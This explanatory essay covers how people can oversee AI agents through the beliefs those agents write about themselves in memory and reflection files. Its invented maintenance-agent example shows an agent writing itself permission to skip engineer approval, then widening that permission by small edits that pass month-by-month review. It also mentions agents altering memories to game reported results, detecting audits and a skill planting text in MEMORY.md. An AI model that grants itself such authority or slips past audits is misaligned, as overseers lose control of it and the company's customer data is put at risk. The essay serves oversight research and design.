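# Overseeing AI agents through the beliefs they write about themselves

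## What a reflection store is and what an overseer would want from it

Some AI agents keep a written memory of what they have done, review it from time to time and write down general conclusions, some of them about themselves. The surrounding software shows the agent these conclusions when it next has to act. Because they are ordinary sentences, a person can read them and, in principle, edit them or keep them out of the memory. People could therefore use the memory to oversee the agent, by following and steering what it concludes about its own abilities and role.

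### Agents, records and reflections

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. An agent runs such a model in a loop. Software around the model passes its output to tools, such as a command line or an email account, and returns the results as new text, which the model uses to produce the next step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this software the harness and scaffold, and notes that the harness can include checkpoints where the agent waits for approval. These checkpoints control the agent's autonomy, which is how far it can decide on actions and carry them out independently.

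The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so everything it works from has to fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, describes the agent as drawing its next action *a* from a distribution π(*a* | *I*, *o*, *m*), where *I* is the standing instruction, *o* is the agent's current observation, and *m* is the part of its memory that the software retrieves. The full memory, *M*, is usually much larger than *m*. On this account, a sentence in *M* that is never retrieved into *m* has no effect on the action, however alarming or reassuring it looks to someone reading the file.

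An episodic record in the agent's memory describes particular events, including what the agent observed, did and was told. A reflection is a general statement that the model writes after reviewing such records. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that fails a coding problem three times, retrieves the records of those failures and writes, "I keep forgetting to handle the edge case where the input list is empty." It stores the sentence, retrieves it on the next attempt and checks for empty inputs. The reflection loop is this process run repeatedly, and the reflection store is the plain-text memory where the reflections accumulate. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential early version, in which each of twenty-five characters in a simulated town used reflection to "draw conclusions about itself and others".

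Luo and colleagues describe a stored reflection as an independent entry, decoupled from the sequence of events that produced it. To trace its origin, a reader needs its provenance, which is the information that shows which records, session and author it came from.

Later sections return to this invented example. An online furniture company has an agent maintain its software. The work includes database migrations, which change the structure of the live database and can destroy customer records if they go wrong. Over two months the agent runs nine migrations, asking the engineer on duty before each one. Eight succeed, one of them only because the engineer first caught an error in the plan. The other fails, and the engineer restores the data from a backup. The agent then reviews its episodic records and writes into its reflection store: "I am reliable at database migrations and need not ask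 before running them."

The first half of that sentence is a claim about the past that anyone with the nine records could check, while the second half is a permission that nobody at the company gave.

### Beliefs about the world, the task and the agent

The same store would also hold other kinds of sentences. "The orders database sits on the second server" is a belief about the world. "Take a backup before altering a table" is a lesson about a task. The sentence about migrations is a self-belief, a stored sentence about the agent's own abilities, habits, values, role or situation. Here "belief" is only a label for stored text and implies nothing about inner experience. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar convention when it says that an agent "believed" something. The paper reports a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to break live agents.

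Some systems store an agent's beliefs about itself separately from its other memories. The general-purpose agent in *Synergy* (2026) sorts long-term memories into eight types, with "self" separate from "user", "insight" and "knowledge". *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) reports on Lita, a workplace companion agent that kept separate stores for facts about each user, patterns in that user's behaviour, and a first-person narrative of its own change. But beliefs about the agent are easy to confuse with other lessons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also gives "always check for empty inputs" as an example of an insight from reflection, and this lesson could come from the same three failures as the sentence about forgetting. Grammar doesn't reliably distinguish the two. The maintenance agent might have written "migrations no longer need sign-off", which has no "I" in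 it but changes the agent's role just as much.

An agent's beliefs about itself deserve separate attention because they can change how autonomously it acts. A mistaken belief about a server causes trouble when a task involves that server, but if the agent is wrong about its own competence, the error affects which jobs it takes on and whether it tells anyone beforehand.

Experiments support the link between what a model estimates about itself and what it attempts. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each earning a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. They chose tasks that a model had an even chance of completing, so accepting every contract, or none, would earn zero on average. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates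 were too high, so the decisions were poor. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, learned from their failures to accept fewer contracts, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

Other studies also found overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), one agent estimated its success rate at 77% after finishing its tasks, but the actual rate was 22%. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), models could either solve a query or delegate it, and they chose to solve more queries than they solved correctly. All of these figures depend on the models tested, and Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell across successive Claude models. The experiments also tested estimates that models produced on request, so they do not show whether a sentence retrieved from a store has a similar influence on behaviour.

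How much a self-belief can affect an agent's actions also depends on the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as a setting of the surrounding system that can be adjusted for each task and tool. If the furniture company's harness blocks every migration until an engineer approves it, the agent's sentence cannot lift the block. The sentence matters where the rules let the agent decide when to ask, and agents are not good at this. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents they studied could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner.

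*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, makes the more general point that stored information can come to authorise later actions. It proposes asking what permits each stored item to influence an action, and whether the item serves as evidence, preference, policy, skill or executable commitment. The migration sentence enters the store as a summary of evidence, but it works as policy if the agent acts on it.

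### Written self-beliefs and the rest of the self-model

The reflection store holds one part of an agent's self-model, which is everything in the system that represents the agent to itself, whether or not anyone can read it. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides a persistent agent into five layers that can change: the model's original training, the later training that shapes its conduct, its self-narrative, its memory, and any further adjustment of its weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets). People can read, compare and revert the self-narrative. They can also read the memory, but they cannot see how strongly a given entry will shape a decision. They have to judge the weights mostly by watching the agent's behaviour. Training might well have given the maintenance agent's model a tendency to press on with database work, and no file would record it.

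The self-narrative layer is often a self-description file, a text file that describes who the agent is and how it should behave. The software loads this file whenever the agent runs. OpenClaw, the open-source framework that Shapira and colleagues used, has several such files, including SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md, and inserts them into the context window on every turn. Tallam compares such a file to a constitution because editing it may change the agent's conduct at once.

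Even so, a self-description file covers only part of what steers an agent. *Synergy* describes its agent's public profile as "not equivalent to the whole agent". The system also keeps a separate store of past action scripts, scores each by how useful it has proved, and feeds selected ones into new tasks. Those scripts can make the agent bolder or more cautious even if nothing under "self" mentions boldness, so an overseer could read every written self-belief and miss their influence.

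### DeChant's case for memory as a means of oversight

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) develops the argument that agent memory could help people keep control. DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, expected agents with good memories of their own past to be more capable and, in several respects, more dangerous. For example, he expected them to be better at sustained deception and liable to retain private information. He also saw four benefits.

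An overseer could use an agent's memories to monitor the agent, control it, explain its actions and limit what it knows. Agents will increasingly work where nobody can watch everything they do, so people will have to rely on them to remember and share what they did. An authority with access to those memories could check that an agent serves its agreed purpose, for example under an export-control regime. And if agents build new plans from remembered episodes, whoever selects the episodes can influence the plans. Explaining why an agent acted also requires an accurate history of what it did. Finally, an agent's own history is the easiest information to keep from it, because that history isn't published anywhere, while an agent with internet access can look up almost any fact about the world. The maintenance agent can read about migrations on many websites, but it can learn how its own nine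 went only from its records.

To secure these benefits DeChant proposed four principles:

1. Users should be able to interpret memories accurately, either directly or through reliable summaries and answers to questions.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. Memories should have a format that lets users isolate them and detach them from the rest of the system.
4. Agents should not be able to edit memories.

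A plain-text reflection store does well on the second and third principles, since anyone can delete a line or move the file elsewhere. It does well on the first only as far as readability goes. A reflection loop is harder to reconcile with the fourth. DeChant accepted some editing while a memory forms, but wanted the agent to leave it intact afterward. He was concerned that an agent whose reward depends on results it reports from memory may do better by altering the memory than by improving the results.

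An agent with a reflection loop never finishes forming memories, because it keeps going back over old events and writing new statements about them. A later decision may draw on a statement without the events it describes. All nine migration records could remain unchanged, as DeChant asks, while the statement written about them leaves out the failure. OpenClaw's defaults depart further from this principle by letting the agent modify its memory files and its self-description files, including its operating instructions.

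One response is to lock the episodic records and require every reflection to cite them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as reflection grounding. An agent that wants to store "API X is unreliable" must cite, say, three concrete failures, which human operators can then look up. The survey concedes that the cited cases may be unrepresentative, and the maintenance agent could cite its eight successes. The survey adds that the problem gets worse with time, since one wrong reflection in a long-running agent can influence thousands of later decisions. Locking therefore preserves DeChant's principle for the records but not for the reflections. Applying the principle to reflections would rule out the loop altogether, so a company that wants the loop has to rely on what people can do about the reflections the agent writes.

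### Three powers and five conditions

An overseer is a person, or a tool acting for one, with authority to inspect and change an agent's memory. Inspection, correction and veto are separate powers. Inspecting means reading a self-belief and tracing its provenance. Correcting means changing, deleting or adding a belief in the store, including by rollback, which restores a memory or file to an earlier version. Vetoing means stopping a belief before it takes effect. This requires an approval gate, a step that holds a proposed change until a person or an automated check accepts it. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard for memory operations, includes such a gate. When an agent proposes to store something, the system displays the difference between the current memory and the proposed one, and commits the change only if a human reviewer approves.

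A system can grant one of these powers without the others. Lita's users could list what the agent remembered and inferred about them and could reset its memory, which gave them some inspection and a blunt form of correction, but they could not see the history of what it had written. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the lifecycle of stored information. Being able to veto an agent's actions also doesn't let an overseer veto its beliefs. An engineer who approves each migration may never see that the agent has written in the store that such approval is unnecessary, and that belief will still be there when someone relaxes the harness.

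For the three powers to be of real use, five things have to be true of the store:

1. The text is accurate. Record accuracy is how well a reflection matches the events it claims to summarise, and a fluent account can lack it. Lita's users rated its memory at or above the midpoint of the scale, while two of its three memory layers had never carried out the step that was supposed to build them up.
2. The text influences behaviour. Behavioural influence is how much the agent's actions change when someone changes the content of a stored belief.
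3. Changes to it last. Tallam argues that restoring a self-description file may leave in place the memories that formed under the edited version. Residual drift is the part of a behavioural change that remains after a rollback.
4. People can review enough of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, interviewed twelve developers who work with coding agents. Eleven reported that as their instruction files grew they rarely read them in full, and that they could not confirm which rules the agent followed.
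5. The text stays informative once audits begin. DeChant warned that an agent with a memory might learn when safety audits come, or what they contain.

These conditions can fail separately, and each failure weakens some of the overseer's powers more than others. If a store is accurate but has no influence on the agent, an overseer can still read it as a log, but editing it achieves nothing. If a false sentence does govern behaviour, an overseer who believes it will be misled about the past, yet deleting it may be the most useful thing to do. Too much text weakens the veto in particular, because reviewers may approve changes without reading them. The fifth condition affects the evidence for the other four, because an overseer learns about accuracy or influence by testing. If the agent writes or acts differently under test, the results may not hold in normal use.

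## How an agent comes to write beliefs about itself

Before an overseer reads a self-belief, software and a language model select which events to consider, what to ask about them and how to word the answer. Each choice can leave out something that happened or add something that didn't. These choices are made at different points in different designs, so the errors to look for also differ.

### The reflection loop in the simulated town

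Park and colleagues gave each of their characters a memory stream, a single list of everything the character had observed, planned or concluded. Each entry is a sentence of plain English with two timestamps, one for when the software created the entry and one for when it last retrieved it. A language model, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, rated the entries, generated questions and drew conclusions.

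An entry is already missing information when it enters the stream. The game server sends a character data only about people and objects within a set visual range, and a short sentence then represents each event.

The model next rates the entry's importance from 1 to 10. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. The model gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8. The software requests this rating only once, when it creates the entry, so an event that looked routine at the time keeps its low score even if it later proves important.

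Reflection starts when the importance scores of the latest events add up to more than 150. For example, 19 date invitations or 76 tidied rooms would be enough. In practice the characters reflected two or three times a day, and sooner on eventful days.

The software then shows the model the hundred most recent entries and prompts it for the three most salient high-level questions they could answer. These questions determine what the model reflects on. For Klaus Mueller, a sociology student in the town, they included what topic he was passionate about and what his relationship was with another student, Maria Lopez. The reflection leaves out any subject the questions don't cover. A question can also introduce an assumption. Asking what Klaus is passionate about presupposes that he is passionate about something, so the model is unlikely to answer that he isn't.

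Each question becomes a search query over the whole stream, including earlier reflections. The software scores every entry *m* against the query *q*:

score(*m*, *q*) = α₁ · recency(*m*) + α₂ · importance(*m*) + α₃ · relevance(*m*, *q*)

Recency is 0.995 raised to the power *h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the entry. It falls by half in a little under six game days. Importance is the rating from 1 to 10. Relevance is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the entry and the query. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The software rescales each of the three values to run from 0 to 1 across the stream and adds them, since Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. It then puts the highest-scoring entries that fit in the context window into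 the prompt.

In the last step, the model generalises from the retrieved entries. It receives them as a numbered list, with a prompt to write five high-level insights and cite by number the entries that support each one. The software stores every insight in the stream as a reflection, with pointers to the cited entries, which show where the insight came from. However, the prompt doesn't call for entries that count against an insight. Those entries stay in the stream, but someone who follows the pointers won't find them.

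### How Klaus Mueller came to be "dedicated"

Klaus's stream included observations that he was reading a book on gentrification, that he was talking to a librarian about his research project, and that a desk in the library was free. When the software prompted for insights, the numbered list began with these three statements:

1. Klaus is writing a research paper.
2. Klaus enjoys reading a book on gentrification.
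3. Klaus is talking with Ayesha Khan about exercising.

The model concluded from the full list that Klaus "is dedicated to his research on gentrification", citing statements 1, 2, 8 and 15.

Park and colleagues identify the second statement as an earlier reflection, not an observation. The software had observed Klaus reading, and the model had inferred that he enjoyed it. Yet the statement has the same standing in the new list as the fact that he is writing a paper, and it helps support a stronger claim about his character.

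Repeating the process produces a tree, with observations as the leaves and reflections above them that grow more abstract at each level. In the tree that Park and colleagues draw for Klaus, the top node is the self-belief that he is highly dedicated to his research. That sentence omits how many hours he worked and whether he had another reason to work them. Elsewhere, the paper mentions that Klaus has a deadline coming, which could explain a long day at the library just as well as dedication could. A reader can recover some of this by following the pointers down to the observations, but this may take several steps because reflections can cite other reflections.

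The researchers wrote a one-paragraph description of every character, and the software split it into separate memories before the simulation began. Each character's memory stream therefore contains entries written by people as well as the model's own conclusions.

Reflections changed what the characters said. When the researchers asked Klaus whom he would choose to spend an hour with, a version of him with only raw observations picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. The version with reflections picked Maria, because both of them cared about research. In a larger test, a hundred people ranked interview answers from several versions of the characters by believability. On a scale that converts rankings into skill scores, the full design scored 29.89 and the version without reflections scored 26.88. A false but plausible reflection could therefore have raised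 a character's score.

Characters also get beliefs about themselves from a short summary, which many prompts include and the software rebuilds at regular intervals. The software searches the stream for the character's core characteristics, current occupation and feeling about recent progress in life, has the model summarise each set of results, and joins the summaries to the character's name, age and traits. The result has wide influence, because the software uses it to plan the character's day, decide how the character reacts and write the character's conversation. In the paper's example, the summary has no pointers to its sources, so it is harder to trace than the reflections behind it.

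### Reflexion and the account of a failure

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) uses reflection more narrowly, to help an agent do better at a task it has just failed. After each attempt, an evaluator judges the result, for instance by running tests on the agent's code or by detecting that the agent keeps repeating an action that achieves nothing. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the verdict and the record of the attempt, then writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try instead. The software puts this account into the prompt for the next attempt. The cycle repeats until the agent succeeds or reaches a limit on attempts.

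The memory usually holds only the last one to three accounts, and all of them go into the prompt, so every stored lesson reaches the model without a search. Older accounts are lost. Each account is also mostly about a single attempt, so it generalises much less than a statement about Klaus's character does.

The trigger heavily influences what the agent writes about. A success ends the cycle, so an agent of this kind writes only about its failures. If the furniture company's maintenance agent had worked this way, it would have written nothing about its eight successful migrations, and its one conclusion would have been about the migration that destroyed data. It would not have written that it was reliable, though it might have become too cautious.

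The account will also be wrong if the verdict is wrong. If the tests reject good code, the model has to explain a failure that did not occur. Even when the verdict is correct, the model can misdiagnose the cause of a failure. A later section reports how often researchers found errors in Reflexion's memories.

### The files of an OpenClaw agent

In agents built on OpenClaw, reflections and self-descriptions are text files in a folder that the project calls the agent's workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* and OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, two pages of its 2026 documentation, describe the main ones:

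| File | What it holds | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | At the start of every session |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name, "vibe" and emoji | At the start of every session |
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including how to use memory | At the start of every session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts, decisions and short summaries | At the start of private sessions with the user |
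| Daily notes | A log of each day | When the agent looks them up |

At the start of a session, the software copies the first four files into the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation. The agent writes the daily notes itself and decides what goes in them, although they look like episodic records. Full transcripts of its sessions are stored in a database outside the workspace, so an overseer who opens only the workspace reads the agent's account of the day and can't compare it with what happened.

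By default the agent can edit all of these files, and OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* encourages it to do so. The template calls the file "yours to evolve" and asks the agent to tell the user about any change. That request is only text in a prompt, so it can't force the agent to comply. An operator who wants stronger protection can run the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they work on a separate workspace instead of the original. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* describes a different starting arrangement for the company's agent, Hermes, in which the user writes SOUL.md and the agent writes a profile of the user, which it may need approval to save.

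OpenClaw agents do much of their writing while they work, and standing instructions tell them when to write. They have no importance threshold like the one that starts a reflection in the simulated town. OpenClaw's default instructions tell the agent to document its mistakes so that it doesn't repeat them, and to put any lesson it learns into AGENTS.md or a file of instructions for a particular kind of task. They also call for a scheduled review every few days that moves lasting facts from the daily notes into MEMORY.md.

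As a result, a conclusion the agent drew from experience can end up in the same file as the operator's rules. If the maintenance agent ran on OpenClaw, it might record "I don't need to ask before running migrations" as a lesson in AGENTS.md, a few lines below the company's instruction to ask. Someone who checked only SOUL.md, where they would expect to find the agent's character, would miss the lesson.

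The files on disk can also differ from what the model reads. OpenClaw puts at most 20,000 characters of any one file, roughly 3,300 English words, into the prompt, and at most 60,000 characters from all the files together. It shortens anything longer and marks where it cut the text. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, a documentation page from July 2026, the full file stays on disk, and the model sees only the shortened copy until it opens or searches the file. An overseer could therefore read a self-belief that the model never received.

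Which files an agent reads also depends on the kind of session. In a group chat, it works without MEMORY.md. When it hands part of a job to a sub-agent, a helper that runs in its own session, it passes on the operating instructions and notes on tools but not SOUL.md or MEMORY.md. If MEMORY.md contained a warning such as "I tend to skip backups", a sub-agent running a migration would not see it.

OpenClaw also revises MEMORY.md through a background process called dreaming, which is separate from Anthropic's process of the same name, covered in a later section. In July 2026, OpenClaw users had to switch dreaming on. A version from later that year, described in OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, runs by default at three every morning. It collects candidate passages from daily notes, session transcripts and a log of what the agent has recently looked up. It then summarises recurring themes, ranks the candidates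 and selects which to add to MEMORY.md.

To qualify, a passage must meet minimums for its overall score, the number of times the agent recalled it, and the number of different searches that found it. The score combines six measures. How well the passage matched past searches counts for 30% and how often it came up for 24%. The variety of searches that found it and its freshness count for 15% each, recurrence over several days for 10%, and the density of concepts in it for 6%. None of the six measures whether the passage is true. A failure that the agent recorded once and never looked up again would not qualify.

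A language model then decides whether to add each surviving passage, merge it with an existing entry or use it to replace one. The model returns only these decisions, and ordinary software assembles the text from the candidate passages, cutting each to about 160 tokens (about 120 words). The agent has therefore done most of the generalising earlier, when it wrote its notes, and the nightly process mainly selects from what it wrote.

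Several safeguards limit the damage from a bad overnight rewrite of MEMORY.md. The software excludes material from untrusted sources, attaches a file name and line numbers to each promoted passage, and saves the previous version of the file. It also rejects any rewrite that would remove more than a quarter of the earlier entries. The documentation credits *Generative Agents* for its approach to provenance. However, the references lead back to a daily note, so a reader can't use them to find anything the note left out.

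### The designs side by side

| Design | What triggers writing | Who writes | Does it cite evidence? | Does it overwrite old text? | How the text re-enters the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Importance of recent events adds up to more than 150 | The model, in answer to its own questions | Yes, with pointers to supporting entries | No, new reflections join the old | A search by recency, importance and relevance, and a summary of the character |
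| Reflexion | A failed attempt | The model, after an evaluator's verdict | No separate citations, but each account concerns one attempt | The oldest accounts drop out | The next attempt's prompt includes every remaining account |
| OpenClaw, the agent's own edits | A mistake, a lesson, a user's request or a scheduled review | The agent, and the user if they wish | Only if the agent chooses to | Yes, the agent can rewrite any line | The session's opening prompt, or a search |
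| OpenClaw, dreaming | A nightly schedule | Software, from passages that a model approves | Yes, by file and line number | It can merge or replace entries, and saves the earlier file | MEMORY.md, at the start of private sessions |

The sentence about migrations would be easiest to trace in the simulated town, where the design requires a list of supporting records, and hardest when an OpenClaw agent writes it directly into a file. When an agent overwrites old conclusions, the file stays short enough to read and is less likely to contain contradictions, but an overseer can't see what the agent used to conclude unless someone keeps earlier versions. The town's stream keeps everything, so two incompatible reflections can stay in it indefinitely, and which one the model sees depends on the search.

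### How a belief shapes the evidence for it

In all of these designs, the agent's conclusions go back into its context, and its next actions become new material for reflection. A belief can therefore help produce the records that later seem to confirm it.

Retrieval is one way this happens. Park and colleagues' formula measures recency from the last time the software retrieved an entry, however old the entry is. Suppose the maintenance agent used this formula and retrieved its migration sentence yesterday. With invented figures, the sentence might score 0.9 for recency, 0.6 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, for a total of 2.4. The record of the failed migration, not retrieved for six weeks, might score close to 0 for recency and 0.9 on each of the other two, for a total of about 1.8. The failure is more important and equally relevant, but if only one entry fits in the prompt, the model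 reads the conclusion without the failure. Retrieving the sentence also resets its recency, which gives it an advantage in the next search.

OpenClaw guards against one version of this problem. Before it searches transcripts for new memories, it removes passages that the agent had recalled from memory, so that it doesn't count old memories as new evidence. But the filter doesn't remove the actions that the agent took because of those memories.

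The second way is through those actions. Klaus's summary and memories feed into his plan for the day. In Park and colleagues' example, Klaus, who is dedicated to his research, chooses to spend the day at his desk drafting his paper. The plan goes into the memory stream, and as he carries it out, the software also records him working on his paper. Observations like these supported the belief that he was dedicated in the first place.

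How much the new records are worth depends on a ratio:

P(records | belief is true) / P(records | belief is false)

The further the ratio is above 1, the more the records support the belief. Before the software wrote anything about dedication, a dedicated student was more likely than an indifferent one to spend a week in the library. Once the belief determines Klaus's timetable, he will spend the week there whether or not he is dedicated. The ratio therefore moves towards 1, and another fifty entries about research add little support for the belief.

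This may not matter much for beliefs about habits, since acting on such a belief can make it true. If Klaus does research every day because his summary describes him as dedicated, the description is fair. Beliefs about ability are different, because an agent doesn't get better at migrations by concluding that it is good at them.

Without the engineer's correction to one plan, only seven of the maintenance agent's nine migrations would have succeeded. If the agent now stops asking, its real success rate is likely to fall, and its records will no longer include errors that an engineer caught beforehand. Failures that show up at once can still correct the belief. But if a migration silently damages a table that nobody opens until the end of the quarter, it would be recorded as a success, and the agent could count it as further evidence that it doesn't need to ask.

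An overly cautious belief can be even harder to correct. If the agent had concluded that it was bad at migrations and passed every one to the engineer, it would get no new evidence from doing migrations itself, and the belief could last for months.

Park and colleagues saw a character's account of herself drift in a related way. Isabella was organising a Valentine's Day party, and other characters suggested ideas that had little to do with her interests, including a Shakespeare reading. She rarely turned them down. Later, when asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. The researchers thought the model's training had made the characters too cooperative. They did not trace the memories behind her answer, but her memory stream included the conversations, so a plausible explanation is that she inferred the interest from records of agreeing politely. The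 simulation lasted only two game days, so it does not show how far such drift would go over months.

An overseer can reduce the problem by checking when the evidence arose. Records from before the agent first wrote a belief cannot be a product of that belief, and neither can the results of tasks that someone else assigned without regard to it. The overseer can identify the earlier records from the timestamps in the town's memory stream, or from the dated notes behind entries that OpenClaw promotes. For the migration sentence, the useful evidence is the nine supervised migrations, including the one the engineer had to correct.

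## What an overseer can learn by reading the store

An overseer who opens a reflection store sees the sentences it contains that day. With the right records, they can also compare two versions of the file, trace a sentence to its source, or follow the agent's beliefs over several months. An agent's software may keep the records for only some of these tasks.

### The current text and the latest change

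An overseer who reads only the current text can catch a belief that is clearly worded and clearly out of bounds. An engineer who finds the maintenance agent's sentence about not needing to ask before migrations can delete it without knowing its history. But she can't tell from the text alone how old the sentence is, whether it replaced a more cautious one, or whether the agent wrote it at all.

A diff compares the file with its previous version and lists the lines that someone added, removed or reworded. An overseer could not notice a deletion without one, because the current file would look complete even if the agent had removed the line "I underestimated how long the customer table would take".

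Diffs also have a weakness, because a reviewer tends to judge each change against the previous version. Suppose the maintenance agent had reached its permission through four small edits instead of one sentence. In January, its store contained the line "I ask the engineer on duty before every migration."

| Month | Text after the edit | Why a reviewer might accept it | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
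| February | "I ask the engineer on duty before every migration on the live database." | The test database holds no customer data | The agent works alone on the test database |
| March | "I ask the engineer on duty before any live migration that could lose data." | Adding an empty column loses nothing | The agent judges which migrations are risky |
| April | "I tell the engineer on duty before any live migration that could lose data." | The engineers nearly always said yes | The agent no longer waits for an answer |
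| May | A new line: "A migration with a fresh backup cannot lose data." | Taking backups is good practice | Almost no migration counts as risky |

By the end of May the agent can take a backup, conclude that the migration is safe, and run it on the live database without asking or telling anyone. The last edit does the most damage, but it looks the most harmless because it leaves the rule about engineers unchanged and reads as a technical lesson rather than a belief about the agent. It is also false, since a backup doesn't include orders that customers place after it.

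### The trend over months and the source of a sentence

Someone who compared May's version with January's would see the problem much sooner than someone who approved each month's edit. An overseer can keep a fixed reference version, such as the last one an engineer read and accepted in full, and compare every new version with both that and the previous one.

The overseer can also count how many edits widen the agent's authority and how many narrow it. If both kinds were equally likely, four widening edits in a row would happen by chance one time in sixteen (½⁴), and ten in a row about one time in a thousand. A long run is a reason to investigate but not proof of a problem, because an agent with a good record may deserve more freedom. The count also depends on someone recognising the May edit as a widening one, which requires reading it together with the rule from April.

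Neither comparison shows why the agent changed the text. An overseer needs the provenance to find that out. The agent might have inferred the line about backups from its own migrations, an engineer tired of being interrupted might have typed it into a chat, or the agent might have copied it from a guide on the internet. The stored words would be the same in each case, but the company would have to correct the inference in the first, talk to the engineer in the second, and stop the agent from saving what it reads online in the third.

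### What investigators could recover from an OpenClaw agent

When an agent edits its files directly, it may not record where a sentence came from. An overseer then has to reconstruct the sentence's source from whatever else the software saved. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, tested how far this is possible with OpenClaw. They installed a February 2026 version on a virtual machine, carried out a series of actions with the agent, and saved a disk image after each one. They then compared consecutive images and read OpenClaw's source code to work out which traces each action left.

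Session transcripts were the richest source. They contained the user's messages, the model's replies, and every tool call with its arguments and result. An agent edits a file by calling a tool, so the transcript preserves the text it wrote. An investigator can go through these calls in order and rebuild approximate earlier versions of a memory file, even if nobody saved copies. Deleting a session doesn't remove this evidence, because the software only renames the transcript and drops it from the index.

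The transcript often also shows what prompted an edit. Gruber and Hilgert suggest tracing each action back to a user's message, a memory entry, a scheduled task or the model's own earlier reasoning. The investigator then classifies the action as something the user directly requested, an interpretation of an ambiguous request, the agent's own initiative, or indeterminate. If an engineer had written "no need to ping me when there's a backup" just before the May edit, the edit would be a rather broad interpretation of a request.

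However, this method misses edits made outside the agent's tools. If the engineer types the line into the file herself with a text editor, no tool call records it. OpenClaw kept backups of its main settings file, which help to date changes to the agent's model and permissions, but the agent's beliefs are stored elsewhere.

The software also didn't save the full text the model received before each decision. It sometimes kept a list of the workspace files it had put into the prompt, with the number of characters from each, but the list might cover only the latest run. An investigator might therefore be able to show that the line about backups was in the store on 3 June, but not that the model had it in its context when it ran a migration that day.

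An overseer can also compare the transcripts with the runtime logs, which are separate. A tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript. But OpenClaw deleted log files more than 24 hours old, so an overseer who starts looking a week after an incident probably can't make this comparison.

Transcripts can include the model's reasoning, which might mention the stored belief behind an action. The reasoning shown depends on the model's provider, and several return only a summary. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they also cite research in which models often left out the cues that had shaped their answers.

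Finally, the agent did not always record the same request in the same way. When the researchers asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md, its file of recurring tasks. Its memory entries also varied between runs, even though the researchers held constant everything they could. So an overseer shouldn't read much into a small change of wording, such as "reliable" one week and "capable" the next, because it may be due only to chance in how the model generates text. A belief missing from one file may also be recorded in another.

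The study covered one version of OpenClaw on one operating system and didn't test how long the traces survive in ordinary use. Its list of file locations will probably go out of date sooner than its findings about what the software fails to save, because OpenClaw was changing quickly. OpenClaw's later documentation already describes transcripts in a database instead of separate files.

### Whether anyone could have altered the records

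Reconstruction of this kind assumes that nobody has rewritten the evidence. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, treat this as one of five things an auditor needs to know about an agent's action: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They grade the last of these, evidence integrity, on four levels:

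- Level 0: anyone with access can change an entry without detection.
- Level 1: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
- Level 2: each entry is linked to the others by a hash, a short code computed from its content, so that changing one entry breaks the links after it.
- Level 3: entries also carry digital signatures, which an outsider can verify without trusting the system that produced them.

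A plain text file that the agent can rewrite is at level 0. The company can raise the level later, but only for the future. If it starts signing the maintenance agent's memory in June, the signatures will show whether anyone changes the file after that date, but not whether the January line about asking the engineer is what the file contained in January. Nian and colleagues make this point about audit records in general, and it is a strong reason to protect a reflection store from the first day.

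They also prove a simple result about missing information. Let *π* be a rule that software can check and *L* the audit record. The check *π*(*L*) returns "comply", "violate" or ⊥, which means that the record doesn't show whether the rule was followed. If the rule depends on a piece of information that none of the relevant entries contains, the result is always ⊥, however many entries there are. Suppose the furniture company has a rule that only engineers may change the conditions for running a migration. If its version history stores the text and date of every change but not the author, nobody can use that history to check any edit against the rule.

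Nian and colleagues compared earlier work on agent safety, monitoring and accountability and found only two approaches with records that would reveal tampering. The delay from keeping such records seems too short to explain why they are rare. The researchers report that Aegis, a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run and writes signed records of them, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Some of the researchers built Aegis themselves. The team had not yet tried a complete audit of a deployed agent, so its results don't show how well an audit based on these records would work.

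The same paper includes a security scan of OpenClaw and its marketplace of skills, which are packages of instructions for particular tasks. The scanner produced 680 warnings and automatically set aside 615 as likely false alarms. One of the remaining 65 concerned a skill that contained an instruction to modify MEMORY.md. A compromised skill could plant text there that influences the agent in every later private session. Nian and colleagues describe this weakness but report no attack that used it, and they note that OpenClaw's security policy deliberately excludes some file changes under the operator's control.

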